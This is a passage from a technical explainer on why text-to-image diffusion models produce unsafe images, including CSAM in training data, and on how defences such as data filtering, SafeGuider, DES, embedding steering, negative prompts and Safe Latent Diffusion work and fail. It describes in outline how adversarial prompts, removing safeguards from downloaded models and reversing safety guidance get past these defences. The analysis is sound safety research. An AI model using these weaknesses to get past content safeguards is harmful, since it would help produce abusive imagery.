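It is harder to say how much this material affected the models. The 1,008 entries are 0.000017 per cent of the 5.8 billion in the dataset. According to the Stanford report, as quoted by 404 Media, the material doesn't necessarily have a drastic influence beyond the model's ability to combine separate concepts, though it probably has some. The report highlights repeated copies as a particular concern because they reinforce images of specific victims. The formula for the weights supports that concern, since five copies of an image count five times as much as one.

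Cleaning the dataset did not change models already trained on it. The Stanford report recommended withdrawing those models where feasible. Runway, which had worked on Stable Diffusion with Stability AI, later removed version 1.5 from the model-sharing site Hugging Face, according to PetaPixel's *Major AI Image Dataset is Back Online After Being Pulled Over CSAM* (2024). The removal did not affect copies people had already downloaded.

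### How often ordinary-looking prompts produce unsafe images

Schramowski and colleagues built the I2P benchmark, short for "inappropriate image prompts", to measure what a model trained on such data produces. They chose seven categories: hate, harassment, violence, self-harm, sexual content, shocking images and illegal activity. They then searched Lexica, a website that stores Stable Diffusion pictures with users' prompts, for 26 keywords describing these categories. For each keyword they collected the prompts of up to 250 pictures, and 4,703 prompts remained after they removed duplicates.

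The search compared the keywords with pictures, so a prompt could enter the benchmark without containing an offensive word. An automatic text scorer rated only about 70 of the prompts, or 1.5 per cent, as toxic. The scorer measures abusive language rather than sexual explicitness, but its result shows that a list of forbidden words would stop very few of the prompts.

The researchers generated ten pictures per prompt with Stable Diffusion 1.4 and ran two classifiers on them, one for nudity and one for inappropriate content in general. The classifiers flagged 39 per cent of the pictures. The rate ranged from 34 per cent for harassment and illegal activity to 52 per cent for shocking images.

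The general classifier used for these figures is oversensitive, and the researchers put its false alarm rate at about 9 per cent. If it wrongly flags that share of harmless images and misses no inappropriate ones, the true share of inappropriate images is nearer to 33 per cent. The prompts were also chosen because they had already led to images resembling the keywords. The benchmark is therefore useful for comparing models and defences, but it can't be used to estimate what share of everyday requests will produce inappropriate images.

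*Mitigating Inappropriateness in Image Generation* (2023) extended the test to more models and found inappropriate output from every one. Paella produced markedly more than the others, although it too was trained on LAION-5B. The training set therefore doesn't explain all the differences between models.

Newer models still produce unsafe images. *Towards Understanding the Safety Boundaries of DeepSeek Models* (2025) used a sample of 671 I2P prompts and reported unsafe images in 39.9 per cent of cases for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Large. The rate for DeepSeek's Janus-Pro-7B was 43.7 per cent, rising to 74 per cent on sexual content. The totals for Stable Diffusion 1.4 and 3.5 are nearly identical, but they come from different sets of prompts and separate evaluations, so they can't establish that the rate stayed the same between versions.

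*Haste Makes Waste?* (2026) reports much lower figures for FLUX Schnell, a fast model, run in four steps without added defences. A nudity detector flagged 4.3 per cent of the images the model generated from I2P prompts, and Stable Diffusion's safety checker flagged 12.8 per cent. Under a repeated-sampling measure, the figures rose to 11.3 and 29.6 per cent. The nudity detector does not detect violence or hate, so its 4.3 per cent is not comparable with the 39 per cent for Stable Diffusion 1.4.

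Human raters avoid some of the problems with classifiers. In *Harmful Content Generation in Text-to-Image Models* (2026), people rated the output of five models. For hate speech, they judged 70 per cent of Stable Diffusion 3.5's images harmful, compared with 62 per cent for FLUX.1-dev and 36 per cent for Juggernaut-XL. They called 63.3 per cent of FLUX.1-dev's safe images clearly realistic, but only 30.9 per cent of its harmful ones.

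### Filtering the training data

If the denoiser averages its training images, the obvious remedy is to remove the disallowed ones. In the two-group example, a filter that finds 90 of the 100 disallowed images reduces their share from 10 per cent to 1.1 per cent. The share falls proportionally less for the phrase that appeared with 60 disallowed and 20 allowed images. If the filter also misses one in ten of those disallowed images, 6 remain beside the 20 allowed ones, and the share falls from 75 per cent to 23 per cent.

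Stable Diffusion 2.0 was an early large-scale test of filtering training images. Its developers filtered out sexual content and nudity, but they used a text encoder that somebody else had trained on unfiltered data. When Schramowski and colleagues repeated their country experiment on version 2.0, biased nudity was less frequent than before but more frequent than in version 1.4 with their own method, which steers generation away from a description of unsafe content. The comparison doesn't isolate the filter's effect, because the new version also had a different text encoder.

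*No Safe Dose* (2026) comes closer to a controlled experiment. It trained models on pools with different shares of unsafe images and found that unsafe output rose with the share but did not fall to zero when the share did. With SafeCLIP, a text encoder modified for safety, a model trained only on images that had passed the filter still gave unsafe output for 9.6 per cent of unsafe prompts. Other encoders gave higher rates, so part of the unsafe output evidently comes through the text encoder.

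The result is unlikely to be due to some oddity of synthetic training images, because training on 1.49 million real images that a filter had passed as safe raised the rate to 23.1 per cent. Unsafe images that the filter missed are harder to rule out as a cause. Some of the remaining output may also be harmless pictures that the classifier flagged by mistake, as happened with I2P.

Filtering training images can leave a model bad at drawing whatever was removed, even if it scores well on general image quality. *No Safe Dose* found no systematic loss of image quality from filtering. *Evaluating Concept Filtering Defenses against Child Sexual Abuse Material Generation* (2025) found that removing pictures of children from training data gave limited protection to models with private weights and none to downloadable ones, and made the models worse at drawing children in harmless scenes.

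Schramowski and colleagues also advise against removing all inappropriate content from the training data, because their defence relies on the model having learned what such content looks like. Their results weaken this argument somewhat, since Stable Diffusion 2.0 combined with their defence did better than either filtering or steering alone. The small amount of inappropriate content that a filter misses may be enough for steering to work.

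Further training can also reduce the benefit of filtering. Developers usually continue training a model after the main run, for instance to improve its style. In *No Safe Dose*, further training on only safe images increased the rate of unsafe output in every condition. A developer who measures safety only before this stage will overestimate the safety of the final model.

### Harmful combinations of harmless concepts

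A filter that judges training images one at a time can't remove a harmful picture that isn't in the training set, but an ideal denoiser would not produce such a picture either. *Interpreting and Improving Diffusion Models from an Optimization Perspective* (2023) expresses the ideal denoiser's estimate of the clean image as a weighted average of training images. As the noise shrinks, nearly all the weight goes to the training image closest to the noisy one. If the process followed these estimates exactly to the end, it would return a training image.

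Real networks can draw new things because they only approximate this average. Suppose each image is two numbers, one for the presence of concept A and one for concept B, and the training set includes images with A alone and B alone but none with both. The exact average gives the combination no weight, but a network that has learned to recover the two numbers separately will produce it on request. This ability makes image generators useful, and it works equally well when the combination has a meaning that neither concept has alone.

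*When Safe Concepts Become Unsafe* (Zhang, Liang and colleagues, 2026) measures this problem. The researchers had a language model answer as people of various ages, faiths and occupations, and suggest pairs of concepts that are acceptable separately but harmful together. Experts kept 51 pairs in six categories, and another language model wrote about 100,000 candidate prompts for them. Software and three annotators reduced these to 5,851 prompts for harmful combinations and 11,702 for single concepts. The researchers then added 500 harmless combinations and some image-editing tasks.

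They tested ten downloadable models, five built on U-Nets and five on transformers, with one image per prompt. A classifier trained for the task judged whether each image showed both concepts and whether its meaning was harmful. The last column of the table counts only the images that showed both concepts.

| Model | Both concepts shown | Both shown and harmful | Harmful, if both shown |
|---|---|---|---|
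| Stable Diffusion 1.4 | 49% | 41% | 85% |
| Stable Diffusion 1.5 | 48% | 41% | 86% |
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 61% | 55% | 90% |
| SDXL | 77% | 72% | 93% |
| Playground 2.5 | 84% | 80% | 95% |
| PixArt-α | 83% | 79% | 95% |
| Stable Diffusion 3.5 | 93% | 91% | 97% |
| FLUX.1 | 99% | 98% | 99% |
| CogView4 | 94% | 92% | 98% |
| Janus-Pro | 74% | 69% | 93% |

Stable Diffusion 2.1, from the series that introduced filtering, produced more harmful combinations of two concepts than the unfiltered 1.5. It was better at putting both concepts in the picture, and a nudity filter would not remove either of them from the training images. More generally, the older models mostly avoided harm by failing to draw what the prompt described. Zhang and colleagues conclude that following instructions better makes a model less safe in this respect.

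The conclusion is sound, but the study's design exaggerates it a little. The prompts deliberately describe a scene in which the two concepts interact harmfully, so a model that draws the scene accurately will almost always draw the harm. The researchers also screened the prompts with FLUX.1 and discarded any whose picture didn't match the intended concepts, which partly explains FLUX.1's 99 per cent. The study doesn't show how often harmful combinations appear by accident.

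The models were most vulnerable in two categories, harassment and defamation, and hate speech and discrimination, where the harm comes from social meaning rather than any single object. They avoided more of the sexual content and the scenes involving regulated goods. Zhang and colleagues suggest that existing safety measures already cover the visible signs of those two categories. The ranking is uncertain because the harassment category has only three pairs and the sexual category five. The classifier is also less reliable on unfamiliar material, as its correlation with human ratings was 0.83 on the study's own images but 0.49 on a separate set of unseen combinations.

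The problem also appears in systems that accept pictures as input. In 510 tests of OpenAI's GPT-image-2, 84 per cent of the text prompts led to a harmful combination. The rate was 67 per cent when the system merged two harmless pictures and 30 per cent when it edited an existing picture to add one concept. The editing rate was lower largely because edits failed. When both concepts did appear, the result was harmful 73 per cent of the time.

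Defences built around single concepts did poorly. Stable Diffusion's image checker caught none of the harmful combinations, and the best of nine methods for concept erasure or related steering still left more than half of the prompts producing harmful images. A text classifier that read the prompts caught 83 per cent of them. Training image detectors on the new material also helped. One detector's score rose from 21 to 91 per cent when the test contained concept pairs it had seen in training, but it reached only 68 per cent on pairs it had not seen.

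## How the prompt enters the denoiser

The denoiser never receives the words of a prompt, only the vectors that a text encoder makes from them before the first step.

### From words to vectors

Stable Diffusion 1.4 first splits the prompt into tokens, which are common words or fragments of words. It adds a start marker and an end marker, then pads the list to 77 entries. The text encoder is a transformer with 12 layers. In each layer, a token's vector takes in information from the tokens before it, so "bank" gets different numbers after "river" than after "savings". *SafeGuider* (Qi, Tang and colleagues, 2025) describes the finished text embedding as a table of 77 rows with 768 numbers in each.

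The encoder comes from CLIP, a model that OpenAI trained to match pictures with captions. Captions of similar pictures therefore tend to get similar vectors even if their words differ, so "a puppy on a lawn" and "a young dog in the grass" produce much the same images.

The row for the end marker is especially useful to a safeguard. The marker comes last, so its row can include information from every token before it. Qi and colleagues measured attention inside the encoder and found that, in every prompt of two test sets, the end marker gathered more from the other tokens than any other token did. They treat its row as a summary of the prompt. They also say that the deeper layers concentrate on the words that carry the meaning, but the evidence for this is weak, because the share of attention going to those words on ordinary captions rose only from 81.3 to 82.1 per cent.

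### Cross-attention in a U-Net

A U-Net reads the text embedding through cross-attention. Each position in the noisy latent, called a patch here, has a list of features h, and each token j has its text vector e_j. Three learned matrices turn these into a query, keys and values:

q = W_Q·h,  k_j = W_K·e_j,  v_j = W_V·e_j

The query comes from the image, while the keys and values come from the text. The layer compares the query with every key and converts the scores into weights that add up to 1:

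a_j = exp(q·k_j/√d) / Σ_i exp(q·k_i/√d)

Here d is the length of the query. The output for the patch is Σ a_j·v_j, a weighted average of the text values, and the layer adds it to the patch's features.

Suppose that a prompt contains "dog", "red" and "ball", and that a ball is starting to form at one patch. Its query is (2, 1, 0, 0), so d is 4 and √d is 2. Each value has two numbers, one for roundness and one for redness. (The numbers in a trained network have no such tidy labels.)

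| Word | Key | q·k | Divided by 2 | Weight | Value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ball | (2, 0, 0, 0) | 4 | 2 | 0.67 | (1, 0) |
| red | (0, 2, 0, 0) | 2 | 1 | 0.24 | (0, 1) |
| dog | (0, 0, 2, 0) | 0 | 0 | 0.09 | (0, 0) |

The output is (0.67, 0.24), which makes the patch much rounder and somewhat redder. A patch where the dog is forming would have a different query and give "dog" most of the weight.

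The U-Net in Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 16 cross-attention layers, and each uses the prompt embedding once per step, so a 50-step run uses it 800 times. The queries change as the picture forms, but the embedding stays the same. A service can therefore check it once, before generation starts, and any correction made then applies to the whole run. The experiment that withdrew a prompt for nudity partway through a run showed that correcting the embedding later is much less reliable.

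### Joint attention in diffusion transformers

The first text-to-image diffusion transformers mostly kept cross-attention. According to *TIDE* (2026), most current ones follow the design of Stable Diffusion 3, which puts text and image tokens into one sequence. Esser, Kulal and colleagues introduced this design in *Scaling Rectified Flow Transformers for High-Resolution Image Synthesis* (2024) because they considered it less than ideal to feed a fixed text representation into the model.

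The image tokens are blocks of 2 × 2 latent positions. Text and image have separate weight matrices, since their vectors mean quite different things, but they meet in the attention step:

Q = [Q_text; Q_image],  K = [K_text; K_image],  V = [V_text; V_image]

The semicolon means that one list follows the other. Every token can now attend to every other token, which gives the four kinds of interaction that *Seg4Diff* (2025) lists: image to image, image to text, text to image and text to text. After the attention step, the model separates the text and image tokens again and passes both updated groups to the next block, as *Generative Models* (2026) describes.

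As a result, the words now share the attention weight with patches of the picture. In a cross-attention layer, the three words shared all of it. If the ball patch can also attend to a neighbouring patch that scores as highly as "ball", then "ball" and the neighbour get 0.40 each, "red" gets 0.15 and "dog" gets 0.05, so the text's share drops from 100 to 60 per cent.

In a real model the image tokens far outnumber the text tokens. *Semantic Steering for Controllable Generation* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Stable Diffusion 3.5 uses 4,096 image tokens and either 154 or 333 text tokens for a picture of 1,024 by 1,024 pixels. Text makes up at most 7.5 per cent of the sequence. Doubling the width and height would reduce that to 2 per cent. *Restoring Semantic Fidelity for Training-Free High-Resolution Image Generation in Diffusion Transformers* (2026) points out that attention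 is also the only part of the architecture that depends on resolution. Services that use a safeguard acting on the text tokens should therefore test it at every picture size they offer.

The other result is that the text vectors now change within each step. Each step starts with the same encoder output, but by the tenth block the vector for "dog" also depends on the noisy picture. A check before generation can examine only the original vectors.

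Stable Diffusion 3 receives the prompt both as a sequence of token vectors and as a single pooled vector that summarizes it coarsely. The model combines the pooled vector with the step number and uses the result to rescale the features in each block. Editing only the token sequence leaves the pooled vector unchanged.

### From one text encoder to several

Early Stable Diffusion models used one CLIP encoder. Stable Diffusion 3 has two CLIP encoders and T5-XXL, a much larger language model that Google trained on text alone. FLUX.1 combines one CLIP encoder with T5-XXL. According to *DiTailed*, models pair the two because CLIP matches the prompt's general meaning to pictures, while T5 supplies a finer understanding of the text. Qwen-Image takes its embeddings from a model that processes both language and images.

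A defender therefore has more components to protect. A CLIP vector for Stable Diffusion 1.4 has 768 numbers and a T5-XXL vector has 4,096, and the two encoders arrange meanings differently, so a classifier trained on one encoder's vectors doesn't work on the other's. Qi and colleagues had to train a new classifier for T5. Li and colleagues argue that some older defences fail on models that use T5 because they rely on a concept occupying a simple, separable region among the vectors of individual tokens, whereas T5 spreads the meaning of a sentence across its tokens according to context.

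### Why a word filter and the denoiser can disagree

A word filter checks the spelling of words in the prompt, but the denoiser's output depends on their vectors. In the ball example, suppose another token has the same value as "ball" and the key (1.9, 0.1, 0, 0). Its weight would be 0.65 instead of 0.67, so the patch would come out almost the same, but a filter with "ball" on its list would not block the prompt. Because the vectors are continuous, those close to the vectors for any given meaning produce almost the same output, and many different prompts can produce such vectors.

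The mismatch causes errors in both directions. A list of forbidden words would block two harmless prompts in Qi and colleagues' data, one describing bridesmaid dresses in nude tones and the other describing medical students practising on simulated gunshot wounds. Meanwhile, OpenAI's moderation service let through 91 per cent of the sexual prompts from I2P, Microsoft's let through 82 per cent, and Amazon's 85 per cent. These figures overstate the danger, because not every I2P prompt leads to an unsafe picture, but they are consistent with the earlier finding that very few I2P prompts contain openly toxic language.

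In *Mitigating Sexual Content Generation via Embedding Distortion in Text-conditioned Diffusion Models*, Ahn and Jung tested seven earlier safeguards against inputs optimized by searching the embedding space with full access to the model. The model still produced some nudity under every safeguard.

A filter can try to close the gap by checking the embedding vectors. GuardT2I, an earlier defence, uses a language model to translate the embedding back into words, then checks those words. In tests by Qi and colleagues, it missed only 25 per cent of the sexual I2P prompts, but it also refused 48 per cent of ordinary photograph captions, which is too many for most services.

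### SafeGuider: checking the embedding and removing tokens

SafeGuider, Qi and colleagues' defence, works in two stages and does not change the image model. The first stage is a small three-layer neural network that takes the end marker's vector and outputs a safety score between 0 and 1. The researchers used 19,860 prompts to train and test it, keeping about a fifth for testing. Of the full set, 9,275 were harmless captions, 8,585 suggested unsafe content in ordinary language, and 2,000 contained strings found by optimization.

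If the score is above 0.5, generation uses the original embedding. Otherwise, the second stage looks for tokens to remove. It ranks the tokens by how much the score improves when each is left out, then searches combinations of them for a prompt with a safety score of at least 0.8 and a summary vector that still resembles the original. The user then gets an image of the remaining harmless content instead of a refusal.

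On Stable Diffusion 1.4, the first stage missed between 1.3 and 5.5 per cent of the prompts in ordinary language and at most 1.1 per cent of the optimized strings. It makes sense that it missed fewer of the optimized strings, because their vectors lie farther from those of the harmless captions. On the researchers' scale, where 0 means that two groups of vectors are distributed identically, the optimized strings were 0.99 from the harmless captions and the prompts in ordinary language were 0.50 away. False alarms were rare, at 0.7 per cent on one set of captions and 0.15 per cent on another. The highest miss rate on FLUX.1 was 6.4 per cent.

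The second stage is less thorough than the first. On sexual I2P prompts it removed 83 per cent of the nudity that a detector found, so some prompts that SafeGuider correctly flagged as unsafe must still have led to nude images. A service that refused every flagged prompt would have let through only the 5.5 per cent that the first stage missed. The second stage also accounts for nearly all the time that SafeGuider adds. On the researchers' computer, generating a picture took 65 seconds without SafeGuider and 77 seconds with it. An extra 12 seconds is tolerable there, but a fast four-step model would take much less time than that to generate the whole picture.

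The reported false alarm rates may be too low. All the harmless test prompts are captions of everyday photographs, whereas many of the unsafe ones come from users of image generators, who often include artists' names and lists of keywords. The classifier could have learned to recognize part of that style instead of the harm. The I2P results give some reason to suspect this. SafeGuider flagged about 95 per cent of the sexual prompts, although only 60 per cent of those prompts produced unsafe images on Stable Diffusion 2.1 without a defence. Testing harmless prompts written by the same kind of user would settle the question, but the published tests don't include any.

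The comparison with other defences is also uneven. Qi and colleagues count a prompt as a success against a text filter if the filter lets it through, even if the resulting picture would be harmless. For defences inside the model, they count only prompts that produce an unsafe picture.

When the researchers optimized prompts against both the image model and their own classifier, at most 1.8 per cent succeeded, because changes that made a prompt look safe usually made its picture safe too. This result is encouraging for a hosted service that accepts only typed prompts. But SafeGuider is a separate program, so someone running a downloaded model can leave it out.

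### Retraining the text encoder

Distorting Embedding Space (DES), a method by Ahn and Jung (NeurIPS 2025), trains the text encoder to give unsafe prompts the vectors of safe ones. The denoiser's weights stay the same.

For each unsafe prompt in the training data, DES picks the safe prompt whose vector is least similar to it. Similarity here means the cosine of the angle between two vectors, which is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are unrelated and −1 if they are opposed. Even the chosen safe vectors turned out to lean slightly towards nudity, so DES subtracts that direction:

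t = s* − α·n/‖n‖

Here s* is the chosen safe vector, n is the vector for nudity, α sets how much to subtract, and t is the target for the unsafe prompt. The encoder then trains on three losses at once:

L = λ·L_safe + (1−λ)·(L_unsafe + L_neutral)

The loss L_unsafe moves the vectors of unsafe prompts towards their targets, and L_safe keeps those of safe prompts near their original positions. L_neutral moves the vector for nudity itself to that of the null prompt, so that the concept no longer has its own direction to exploit. The weight λ balances the losses.

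The training data contain 6,911 pairs of safe and unsafe prompts in plain language, and no adversarial prompts. The method still worked on adversarial prompts, whose vectors pointed towards nudity before training and away from it afterwards. These vectors evidently lie in the same region as those of the plain-language prompts, so training moved both.

The table gives the results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 alongside three earlier defences. Safe-CLIP and AdvUnlearn also change the text encoder, while ESD changes the U-Net. "Existing prompts" is the share of adversarial prompts that produced nudity, averaged across four public collections. "Full access" is the same average for inputs optimized against the defended model. "Text match" measures how well pictures fit harmless prompts, and higher is better.

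| Defence | Existing prompts | Full access | Fréchet distance | Text match |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.0% | 75.7% | 16.6 | 26.5 |
| Safe-CLIP | 37.3% | 41.2% | 17.5 | 25.7 |
| ESD | 15.4% | 28.3% | 17.8 | 25.3 |
| AdvUnlearn | 1.4% | 7.2% | 18.9 | 23.8 |
| DES | 0.5% | 6.5% | 15.4 | 25.5 |

DES is only slightly ahead of AdvUnlearn on safety, and Ahn and Jung give no error bars, so it is uncertain which is safer. Its advantage is clearer on ordinary pictures, which it damages less. One of the four kinds of full-access test still succeeded 18 per cent of the time, which the average does not show.

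Once trained, the new encoder doesn't slow image generation. Training takes 90 seconds for the CLIP encoder of Stable Diffusion 1.5, but that figure doesn't apply to newer models. For T5-XXL, one pass through the data took 160 minutes on hardware short of memory, and the method makes two passes. The protection was also weaker on FLUX.1, perhaps because the researchers had to retrain each encoder separately. DES reduced the success rate of existing prompts on that model from 56 per cent to about 9 per cent.

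Extending the method to violence, hate and other categories cut the average share of unsafe images on I2P from 30 to 1.9 per cent. The extension required 8,931 more pairs of prompts and made ordinary pictures worse, raising the Fréchet distance to 19.1.

Images from some harmless prompts probably degrade more than these averages suggest. L_safe is designed to constrain a safe prompt less if its vector lies close to the one for nudity, which would include a request for a classical statue or a breastfeeding leaflet. The Fréchet distance is based on captions of everyday scenes, so it would hardly reflect this damage. DES changes only the weights of the encoder, which is a separate component, so someone with a downloaded model doesn't have to keep the altered version.

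### Steering the text inside a transformer

Li and colleagues' method acts later, on the text vectors inside the transformer, and needs no training. They added random noise to the output of one block at a time in Stable Diffusion 3.5, which has 24 blocks, to find where a concept takes shape. Noise in an early block made the whole picture unrecognizable. In a middle block it spoiled the main subject, such as a celebrity's face, and in a late block it changed only fine detail.

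They therefore measure the concept in the middle. They write pairs of prompts that differ only in the concept, for example by naming a celebrity in one and an unnamed person in the other. Halfway through denoising, they record the vectors of the differing words after block 10. The steering vector is the average difference over n pairs, scaled to a chosen length l:

v = (1/n)·Σ (x_safe − x_unwanted),  steering vector = l·v/‖v‖

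During generation, the program adds this vector to every text token in blocks 3 to 10, at every step. (Edits to the attention weights can also remove a concept, but they change the model permanently.)

Although the vector comes from a middle block, adding it only to middle blocks has little effect. A celebrity detector's score was 0.60 without steering and 0.55 with steering in several middle blocks. Steering several early blocks lowered the score to 0.32 but distorted the pictures. Steering early and middle blocks together lowered it to 0.02. The early blocks apparently determine too much of the picture for a change to the text in the middle blocks to undo.

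The detector's nudity score fell from 0.74 to 0.22 on Stable Diffusion 3.5, nearly a third of its original value, and from 0.36 to 0.02 on FLUX.1. Ordinary pictures became slightly worse, with the Fréchet distance rising from 17.9 to 18.6 on Stable Diffusion 3.5 and from 19.8 to 20.1 on FLUX.1. Li and colleagues call the extra computation negligible, which is plausible because adding one vector to a few hundred tokens takes very little work compared with running a block.

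The tests can't support their further claim of strong robustness to adversarial prompts. The prompts came from existing collections made for older models, and some barely worked on FLUX.1 even without steering. In one collection, the undefended model scored only 0.075, which steering reduced to 0.016. Nobody in the study optimized a prompt against the steered model, as Ahn and Jung did with theirs. The method also needs a separate vector for each concept and someone to decide what should replace that concept, so it suits a known list of people or styles better than an open-ended category such as harassment. Like SafeGuider, it gives no protection on a downloaded model.

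### Text that appears in the picture

The encoder processes words meant to appear on a sign or poster together with the description of the scene. In *When Scene Text Hijacks the Scene*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) found that these words can also influence the rest of the picture. In safety tests on FLUX.2 [dev], they reduced how often this happened from 97.5 to 65.0 per cent by masking part of the text embedding during the first 20 denoising steps.

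## Guidance: how the prompt's influence is strengthened, reversed and corrected

Feeding the prompt to the denoiser is seldom enough to make a picture follow it closely. Most text-to-image systems therefore exaggerate its effect with classifier-free guidance, a method that Jonathan Ho and Tim Salimans introduced in 2022. As Schramowski and colleagues explain, the training program drops the caption from a fixed share of the examples, so one network learns to predict the noise both with a prompt and with the null prompt. At each step of generation, the sampler combines the two predictions:

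ε_w = ε_∅ + w·(ε_c − ε_∅)

Here ε_∅ is the prediction with the null prompt, ε_c is the prediction with the user's prompt, and w is the guidance weight. At w = 0 the prompt has no effect, and at w = 1 the result is the ordinary prediction with the prompt. Weights above 1 move the result past ε_c in the direction from ε_∅ to ε_c. Weights up to about 20 are typical, and 7.5 is a common choice for Stable Diffusion. The same formula works for clean estimates and for the velocities of rectified flow, because both depend linearly on the predicted noise.

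### Why guidance multiplies the odds

An ideal noise prediction points away from the region where noisy images are most common. If p(x_t) is the density of noisy images at some step, then

ε_∅ = −√(1−ᾱ_t)·∇ log p(x_t)

where ∇ log p is the direction in which the logarithm of the density rises fastest. The prediction with a prompt has the same form, with p(x_t|c) in place of p(x_t). Putting both into the guidance formula gives

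ε_w = −√(1−ᾱ_t)·∇ log [ p(x_t)·( p(x_t|c) / p(x_t) )^w ]

The ratio in the inner brackets is above 1 for images that the prompt makes more likely and below 1 for the rest. Guidance raises it to the power w. If the same reweighting held for finished images, the odds of getting a disallowed one would be

new odds = odds without the prompt × (odds with the prompt / odds without the prompt)^w

In the two-group example, 10 per cent of the images are disallowed, which is odds of 1 to 9. If a prompt raises the share to 30 per cent, or odds of 3 to 7, it multiplies the odds by about 3.9, and guidance multiplies them by 3.9 to the power w.

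| Guidance weight | Disallowed share by the odds formula | Disallowed share from an exact deterministic sampler |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 10% |
| 1 | 30% | 30% |
| 2 | 62% | 50% |
| 3 | 86% | about 65% |
| 7.5 | over 99.9% | about 93% |

The last column comes from following an ideal denoiser's guided predictions from pure noise to a finished image in very small steps. It differs from the formula because the sampler reweights noisy images at each noise level, which is not the same as reweighting the finished images and then adding noise.

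The row for w = 2 can be checked by hand. A number at 0 is equally far from both groups at every noise level, so its clean estimate is always −0.8 with the null prompt and −0.4 with the prompt. The guided estimate is then −0.8 + 2 × 0.4 = 0, and the number stays where it is. Starting numbers above 0 end at the disallowed image, and those below 0 end at the allowed one. Half of all starting numbers are positive, so the sampler produces disallowed images 50 per cent of the time, rather than the 62 per cent given by the odds formula. A real sampler also takes large steps with an imperfect denoiser, so the formula is better for predicting the direction of an effect than its size.

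Even so, both columns show that an ordinary guidance weight can turn a moderate association in the training data into a near certainty. Guidance can also reduce unsafe output: by the formula, a prompt that lowers the disallowed share from 10 to 5 per cent without guidance would lower it to 0.04 per cent at w = 7.5. Capping the weight is therefore a weak safety measure, because it would reduce unsafe output from prompts that make it more likely but increase it from prompts that make it less likely.

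High weights can also push estimates outside the range of the training images. At w = 7.5, the guided clean estimate for a number at 0 is −0.8 + 7.5 × 0.4 = 2.2, although no training image has a value above 1. Schramowski and colleagues point out that such estimates lower the quality of the picture. A strong safety correction can push the estimates further out of range.

### Negative prompts

A negative prompt takes the place of the null prompt in the formula:

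ε = ε_n + w·(ε_c − ε_n)

People mostly use negative prompts to avoid flaws such as blur or extra fingers, but an operator can also enter a description of unsafe content as the negative prompt. The guided odds are then the odds under the user's prompt raised to the power w, divided by the odds under the negative prompt raised to the power w − 1.

Suppose that 90 per cent of the images matching the negative prompt are disallowed. At w = 7.5, the formula gives the prompt with a 30 per cent share odds of about one in a billion of producing a disallowed image. But if the user's prompt has a disallowed share of 95 per cent, the result is still disallowed more than 99.9 per cent of the time. The negative prompt therefore works well against accidental associations but fails when the user's prompt is tied to the disallowed content at least as strongly as the negative prompt is.

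Yu and Moon's measurements fit this pattern. They tested Stable Diffusion 1.4 and averaged the results of four safety classifiers. A negative prompt reduced the share of unsafe images from 25.2 to 14.7 per cent on I2P, where few prompts are explicit, but only from 78.5 to 72.7 per cent on Ring-A-Bell, a collection of adversarial prompts for nudity.

Schramowski and colleagues object to operators using negative prompts for safety because the prompts tend to change the whole picture and because users lose a tool they need for other purposes.

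### Safe Latent Diffusion

Schramowski and colleagues' own method, Safe Latent Diffusion (SLD), keeps the null prompt and adds a third prediction, ε_S, from a fixed safety description. Their description lists 20 terms, including hate, violence, nudity and weapons. The new prediction is

ε_safe = ε_∅ + w·(ε_c − ε_∅ − γ), with γ = μ·(ε_S − ε_∅)

The term γ is the safety guidance, and μ sets its strength separately for each value in the latent. If μ is 1 everywhere, the formula reduces to ε_∅ + w·(ε_c − ε_S). A negative prompt gives ε_S + w·(ε_c − ε_S), which differs only in its first term. This explains why, as the researchers observed, SLD at its maximum setting often behaves much like a negative prompt.

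At lower settings, SLD applies the correction to only part of the latent:

μ = min(1, |s·(ε_c − ε_S)|) where ε_c − ε_S < λ, and μ = 0 elsewhere

The threshold λ determines which values receive the correction, and the scale s determines how quickly it reaches full strength. (The original paper prints "max" instead of "min", but its explanation describes a cap at 1, and Yu and Moon write the formula with "min".)

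Two further settings control timing. During a warm-up of up to 20 steps, the sampler leaves out the correction γ so that the composition can form as it would without the defence. Momentum adds a running average of earlier corrections to the current one. This average builds up even during the warm-up, so the correction starts strongly if the early steps kept moving the image towards unsafe content.

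The original 2022 results come from Stable Diffusion 1.4 with 50 steps. "Flagged" is the share of I2P images that at least one of two classifiers labeled inappropriate.

| Setting | Warm-up steps | Flagged | Fréchet distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | – | 39% | 14.4 |
| Negative prompt | – | 18% | not given |
| SLD, weak | 15 | 29% | 15.8 |
| SLD, medium | 10 | 19% | 16.9 |
| SLD, strong | 7 | 13% | 18.3 |
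| SLD, maximum | 0 | 9% | 18.8 |

Schramowski and colleagues believe most of the 9 per cent still flagged at the maximum setting were false alarms. In their examples of nudity, the medium setting tended to add a bikini and the stronger ones something more like a dress. The weak setting could remove splashes of blood but not severe injuries.

The method also reduced the bias found in pictures of people from different countries. The share of pictures for Japan that showed nudity fell from over 75 per cent to 12 per cent, close to the new average of about 9 per cent. Countries whose pictures showed more nudity before the correction still tended to have more after it, with a rank correlation of 0.52.

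The researchers say that SLD doesn't harm image quality, and that people even slightly preferred its pictures. The evidence for this is weak. Between 59 and 64 per cent of judgments rated the SLD picture better than or equal to the original, but this counts every tie in SLD's favour. The Fréchet distance, for which lower is better, also rose at every setting.

SLD needs no training, and an operator can change what it suppresses by editing a line of text. It adds a third network evaluation to the usual two at each step, so it takes roughly 50% more computation. Schramowski and colleagues warn that reversing the sign of the safety term would steer a model towards the content the term normally suppresses.

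### Why a fixed term is too weak and too strong

The cap on μ keeps the correction from damaging the picture, but it also limits what SLD can do against an explicit prompt. For the earlier prompt with a 95 per cent disallowed share and a safety description at 90 per cent, the odds formula still gives 97 per cent disallowed images when μ is 1 everywhere and w is 7.5. Yu and Moon found real cases like this, in which the maximum setting changed the picture drastically but left it just as unsafe.

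They also criticize the mask for applying a stronger correction where the prompt's prediction differs more from that of the safety description, although one would expect the opposite. If the two predictions were identical, μ would be 0 and there would be no correction. At the medium setting, a difference of 0.001 is enough to reach the cap, so this flaw probably matters most at the weak setting. The threshold seems a more serious problem. A latent value qualifies whenever ε_c − ε_S is below λ, even if the difference is large and negative. At the maximum setting λ is 1, so nearly every value qualifies. In Yu and Moon's pictures of the mask, the correction spreads over harmless parts of the image as the setting rises.

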